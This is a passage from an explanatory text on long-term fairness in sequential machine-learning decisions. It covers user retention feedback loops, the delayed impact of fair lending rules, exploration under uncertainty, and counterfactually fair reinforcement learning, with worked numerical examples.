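In a bandit model, today's choice does not affect who arrives tomorrow. Suppose the job site runs algorithm D, which succeeds for 95% of men and 35% of women. In the model, just as many women will visit the next day, with the same prospects. In reality, some women who don't find a job will stop visiting, and others will spend longer out of work and become less attractive to employers.

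An arm that looks fair today can widen gaps later. Suppose C finds jobs for half of the men and half of the women, but the women's jobs are mostly temporary. C has no gap in the first month, but within a year more women have interrupted work histories, and algorithms such as F then work less well for them. The arm with the highest reward today can also lose reward later by driving users away.

### Whether fairness pays when users can leave

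Gao and Feng's commercial argument for fairness was that badly served groups leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe this process with a simple equation:

$$N_k(t+1) = \pi_k N_k(t) + \beta_k.$$

N_k(t) is the number of users from group k in period t, π_k is the share who stay, and β_k is the number of newcomers. If π_k is constant, N_k(t) settles at β_k / (1 − π_k).

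Suppose that 100 men and 100 women join the job site every month. If the site succeeds for at least half of a group, 90% of the group's users stay for another month; otherwise, 50% do. The site has run B for years, so it has 1,000 users of each sex, and it is now considering switching to D.

| Successful searches per month | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| First month after the switch | 1,240 | 1,300 |
| Second month | 1,240 | 1,160 |
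| Long run | 1,240 | 1,020 |

D earns more at first, but the number of women falls to 600 in the second month and eventually to 200. B is then fairer and has the higher reward.

This result depends on how both groups respond. Small monthly differences compound, so B wins in the long run if women's retention falls below about 88%, well above 50%. But D also serves men much better than B does. If that raised men's retention from 90% to 92%, D would earn more again, even with half of the women leaving every month. In a version where the share who stay equals the success rate, the possibility of leaving makes D, the unfair arm, more profitable. D ends up with about 2,000 men and 154 women, and has six times as many successes as B.

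Retention gives the operator a reason to avoid unfairness only if other conditions also hold. Users must have an alternative, which people applying for a state benefit do not have. The operator must care about later months and be unable to replace the people who leave. The gap must also be connected to whatever makes people leave. Algorithm A succeeds for 65% of women, so in this model it keeps both groups and earns 1,550 a month. Retention is therefore a reason to avoid D but not A, unless women know how much better men do and leave because of it.

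Zhang and colleagues study a decision-maker who minimises the average error in each period. A larger group counts for more in the average, so the decisions suit it better, more of its members stay, and it grows further. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, once the groups' shares start to shift, the shift continues in the same direction. This can happen even if the decision-maker uses the same cut-off for both groups, approves equal shares of each, or equalises their false positive rates. If people leave because of errors, equalising the groups' error rates keeps each group's size in proportion to its number of newcomers.

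They generally advise equalising whatever drives people away. That preserves the balance between groups, but not necessarily the number of users. If half of each sex left every month, the job site would have 200 men and 200 women. The groups would be balanced, but everyone would be much worse off than with 1,000 of each.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same feedback can start even when the groups are equal. In one example, a system chooses a single number for all its users. The ideal number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. If the groups are the same size, choosing 0 gives the lowest average loss. Everyone then has a loss of 1, and about 37% of users stay each round.

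Now suppose that chance makes one group 52% of the users. The system moves slightly towards that group's ideal, and about 40% of the larger group and 34% of the smaller one stay. The difference in their shares grows by roughly 10% per round, until the system suits one group almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. The favoured group's losses approach zero, so nearly all its members stay, and the system ends up with many more users than it had when it was fair. The example therefore does not show that fairness benefits the system.

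To prevent the spiral, Hashimoto and colleagues train the system for the worst plausible mix of users. Their method ignores small losses and gives extra weight to large ones. It requires a minimum size for the smallest group, but not knowledge of who belongs to which group. They tested it on text autocompletion with 1,000 online workers, who copied tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. Among those assigned African-American English, the estimated share willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%, while it fell slightly in the other group. These figures come from a survey question, and the researchers simulated the later rounds, so nobody observed users leaving.

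Equal error rates and protection of the worst-off group are both forms of outcome fairness, but neither depends on how a person would have fared with a different attribute. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore control only some aspects of fairness, and consider it unsuitable for loans or admissions.

### When a fairness rule harms the protected group

Retention may give operators a reason to adopt a fairness rule. However, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a rule can leave the protected group worse off later. Its main example is a bank that sets a minimum credit score for loans. A borrower's score rises if they repay and falls if they default.

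Suppose the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Repaying raises the borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In the smaller of two groups, 30% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 75% chance, and the remaining 40% have a 30% chance. The bank always lends to the applicants most likely to repay.

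| Share of the smaller group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 30% (highest profit) | +10.5 |
| 60% | +14.3 |
| 80% | +3.3 |
| 90% | −2.3 |

Lending to more people in a group helps the group up to a point, then helps it less than profit maximisation would, and eventually harms it. Suppose that 90% of the larger group have a 95% chance of repaying, and that the bank must lend to equal shares of both groups. Refusing good borrowers in the larger group is expensive, so if the smaller group makes up less than about 23% of applicants, the bank lends to 90% of each group. The smaller group then loses an average of 2.3 points, when it would have gained 10.5 without the rule.

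Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal lending rates, either across all applicants or only among those who would repay, can raise the protected group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In their model, maximising profit never lowers the average score, provided the bank requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to benefit. That condition holds in this example but might not hold for a lender who profits from loans that borrowers cannot afford. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the protected group, because it then lends too little to begin with.

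Both rules restrict decisions by comparing group rates, so they neither apply the counterfactual test of Kusner and colleagues nor limit outcomes. Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the policy that most raises the protected group's average score, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. Here the bank would lend to 60% of the smaller group, at a cost of 7.5 units per 100 of its applicants. The bank would have to predict accurately how loans affect scores. The model also covers only one period and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's average score unchanged.

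These early results, from 2018 and 2019, led researchers to include delayed effects in the problem the system solves. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) treats the delayed effect of each prediction as a reward and lets a designer set several limits on it. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes similar work on bandits, in which the learner estimates delayed effects from later data and uses the estimates to choose arms. *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* looks for one fixed policy that leads to a chosen fair state in the long run, whatever the starting point.

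### Refused applicants and missing evidence

The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that this harms groups that lenders already have little data about.

Suppose that 85% of borrowers in each of two groups would repay, and that a bank stops lending to a group if fewer than 80% of that group's past borrowers have repaid. If the bank has made only ten loans to one group, there is an 18% chance that fewer than eight borrowers repaid. The bank would then stop lending to that group and, with no new loans to learn from, never discover its mistake. If it has made 1,000 loans to the other group, the same mistake is practically impossible there.

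Lee and colleagues propose exploring more when the decision-maker is more uncertain, for instance by raising the chance of a loan for applicants whose repayment is hard to predict. In simulations with varying degrees of bias in the data, this improved standard fairness measures without an explicit fairness constraint and without reducing the lender's utility. The method does not enforce decision fairness or outcome fairness. It improves fairness because the lender was turning away good borrowers it knew too little about, so it would not resolve a conflict between fairness and utility that remains once the lender knows how likely applicants are to repay.

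Random exploration can also give two people with identical features different decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that this could break non-discrimination law in some places, and that exploration may be unjustifiable in areas such as employment, criminal justice and essential financial services. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that exploratory loans can also harm borrowers who are less likely to repay. With the score changes above, a loan raises the expected score of someone with an 85% chance of repaying by 27.5 points, but lowers the expected score of someone with a 50% chance by 25 points.

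### Equal gains over the long run

An operator can also limit the attribute's causal effect on what happens to people over time. Hu and Zhang, in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022), measure long-term fairness by the attribute's effects along chosen causal paths through successive periods. They maximise utility subject to limits on short-term and long-term unfairness.

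Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, concentrate on how decisions change people's qualifications, such as credit scores or skills. Let V(π, s) be the average total gain in qualifications under policy π if an intervention sets everyone's attribute to s. They require

$$V(\pi, s^+) - V(\pi, s^-) = 0.$$

This is a standard of outcome fairness in which the outcome is the person's progress, not the operator's reward. During training, the method maximises reward minus a penalty on the square of this difference.

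Suppose that over two years a training programme leaves men with an average gain of 12 points and women with 7. The 5-point difference has three parts. Men might have gained 2 points more than women even if nobody had been trained, because of conditions outside the programme. Another point might come from the immediate effects of giving men more training, and the last 2 from delayed effects, because early training helps men benefit from later opportunities. Lear and Zhang call these the spurious, direct and indirect effects of the policy. Separating them helps the operator decide whether to change who gets training now or to look at what happens afterwards.

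Short-term and long-term fairness standards can conflict. Lear and Zhang cite work from 2024 in which forbidding the attribute from directly influencing decisions made long-term fairness harder to achieve. If women start out with fewer opportunities, a policy may have to treat them differently to give them equal progress. But Lear and Zhang find that their standard need not conflict with "benefit fairness", a short-term standard for the outcomes of decisions.

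Equal gains do not remove existing gaps. If men start at 60 points and women at 40, and both gain 10, the policy meets the criterion but the difference is still 20 points. An operator who wants both groups to end up equally qualified would have to limit the difference in final levels, which might require larger gains for women.

### Counterfactually fair reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning extends bandits to settings where actions change a person's state, and the learner tries to maximise total reward over many steps. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness to this setting and require decisions to be fair at every step.

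One example is PowerED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids. Every week, a system assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer one or a conversation with a counsellor, based partly on the pain they reported. Hispanic patients may report less pain for cultural reasons, so the system could give them less of the counsellors' time even if it did not use ethnicity as an input. One week's pain and treatment also affect the next week's pain, so the influence of ethnicity carries over.

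Wang and colleagues hold a patient's past treatments fixed when they imagine the patient with a different attribute, such as sex, because nobody can undo those treatments. If the system denied a woman counselling in week one because of her sex, the test in week two compares her with a man who was also denied it. The standard therefore prevents new unfair decisions but does not require compensation for old ones. A stricter version would also make decisions independent of past treatments, which would lower the achievable reward.

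The method estimates what each patient's state would have been in every group. Suppose that average pain in week one is 5 in group 1 and 6 in group 0, and that the expected pain in week two is

$$0.5 \times \text{last week's pain} + 3 - 2 \times \text{counselling} - 0.5 \times \text{group},$$

where counselling is 1 if the patient spoke to a counsellor and 0 otherwise. A patient in group 1 reports pain of 4, speaks to a counsellor and then reports 3.

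1. In week one, the patient was 1 point below their group's average. In group 0, they would therefore have reported 6 − 1 = 5.
2. In week two, the formula predicts 2.5 for the patient as they are. They reported 3, so their individual deviation is +0.5.
3. With last week's pain at 5 and the group changed to 0, the formula predicts 3.5. Adding the same deviation gives 4.

Correcting only for the direct effect of group in week two would give 3.5, because it would miss the half point carried over from week one. The learner then receives both values, 4 for group 0 and 3 for group 1, in place of the reported state. The patient's pair would have been the same in either group, so any policy based on the pair is counterfactually fair if the estimates are right. The method also averages each patient's estimated rewards across the groups. Fairness does not require this, but it helps the learner find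 the fair policy with the highest reward. Wang and colleagues prove that if the system's dynamics do not change over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the current pair, so standard learning algorithms can find it.

The second and third steps assume that individual deviations are additive, so a patient half a point above the prediction in one group would also be half a point above it in the other. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) also requires decision fairness, but relaxes this assumption by matching ranks instead of deviations. A patient whose pain is higher than that of 80% of comparable people in their own group is assigned the pain value at the same rank in the other group. This works even if pain varies much more in one group.

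The newer method still assumes that a single hidden number determines each measurement and that the measurement always increases with it. Both methods avoid the lottery Nilforoshan and colleagues derived, because they assume that each patient has one definite counterfactual state. In Silva's test-score example, this assumption means setting the correlation ρ to 1, which no data can confirm.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on data from 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would have differed if the attribute alone had changed.

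| Attribute | Policy uses all variables | Attribute left out | Additive method | Rank method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 45% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| Ethnicity | 46% | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Sex | 66% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Age | 35% | 13% | 10% | 10% |

Leaving the attribute out removed most of the unfairness, and the rank method usually removed more. For sex, the rank method did slightly worse than leaving sex out, possibly because errors in estimating the counterfactual states outweighed the small influence of sex that remained. The comparison may favour the rank method, because the researchers also used it to estimate how patients' states would have differed.

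The rank method lost little reward, but there was little to lose. Its estimated reward was between 57.26 and 57.41, compared with 57.25 to 57.49 for the policy that used all variables and about 57 for choosing calls at random. For sex, the policy that used all variables beat random choice by 0.47, and the rank method gave up 0.21 of that gain. The estimates varied by about 0.5 between repetitions, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether fairness removed almost none of the gain or almost half of it.

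The trade-off is clearer in simulations. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues generated data with non-additive deviations, the rank method earned less reward than the unrestricted policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who present *PyCFRL*, a software library for the additive method, report values on another artificial dataset of 7.36 for the fair policy, 8.61 for the unrestricted policy and −1.44 for random choice. The fair policy therefore gave up about an eighth of the unrestricted policy's improvement over random choice, while reducing the share of decisions that depended on the attribute from 41% to 4%.
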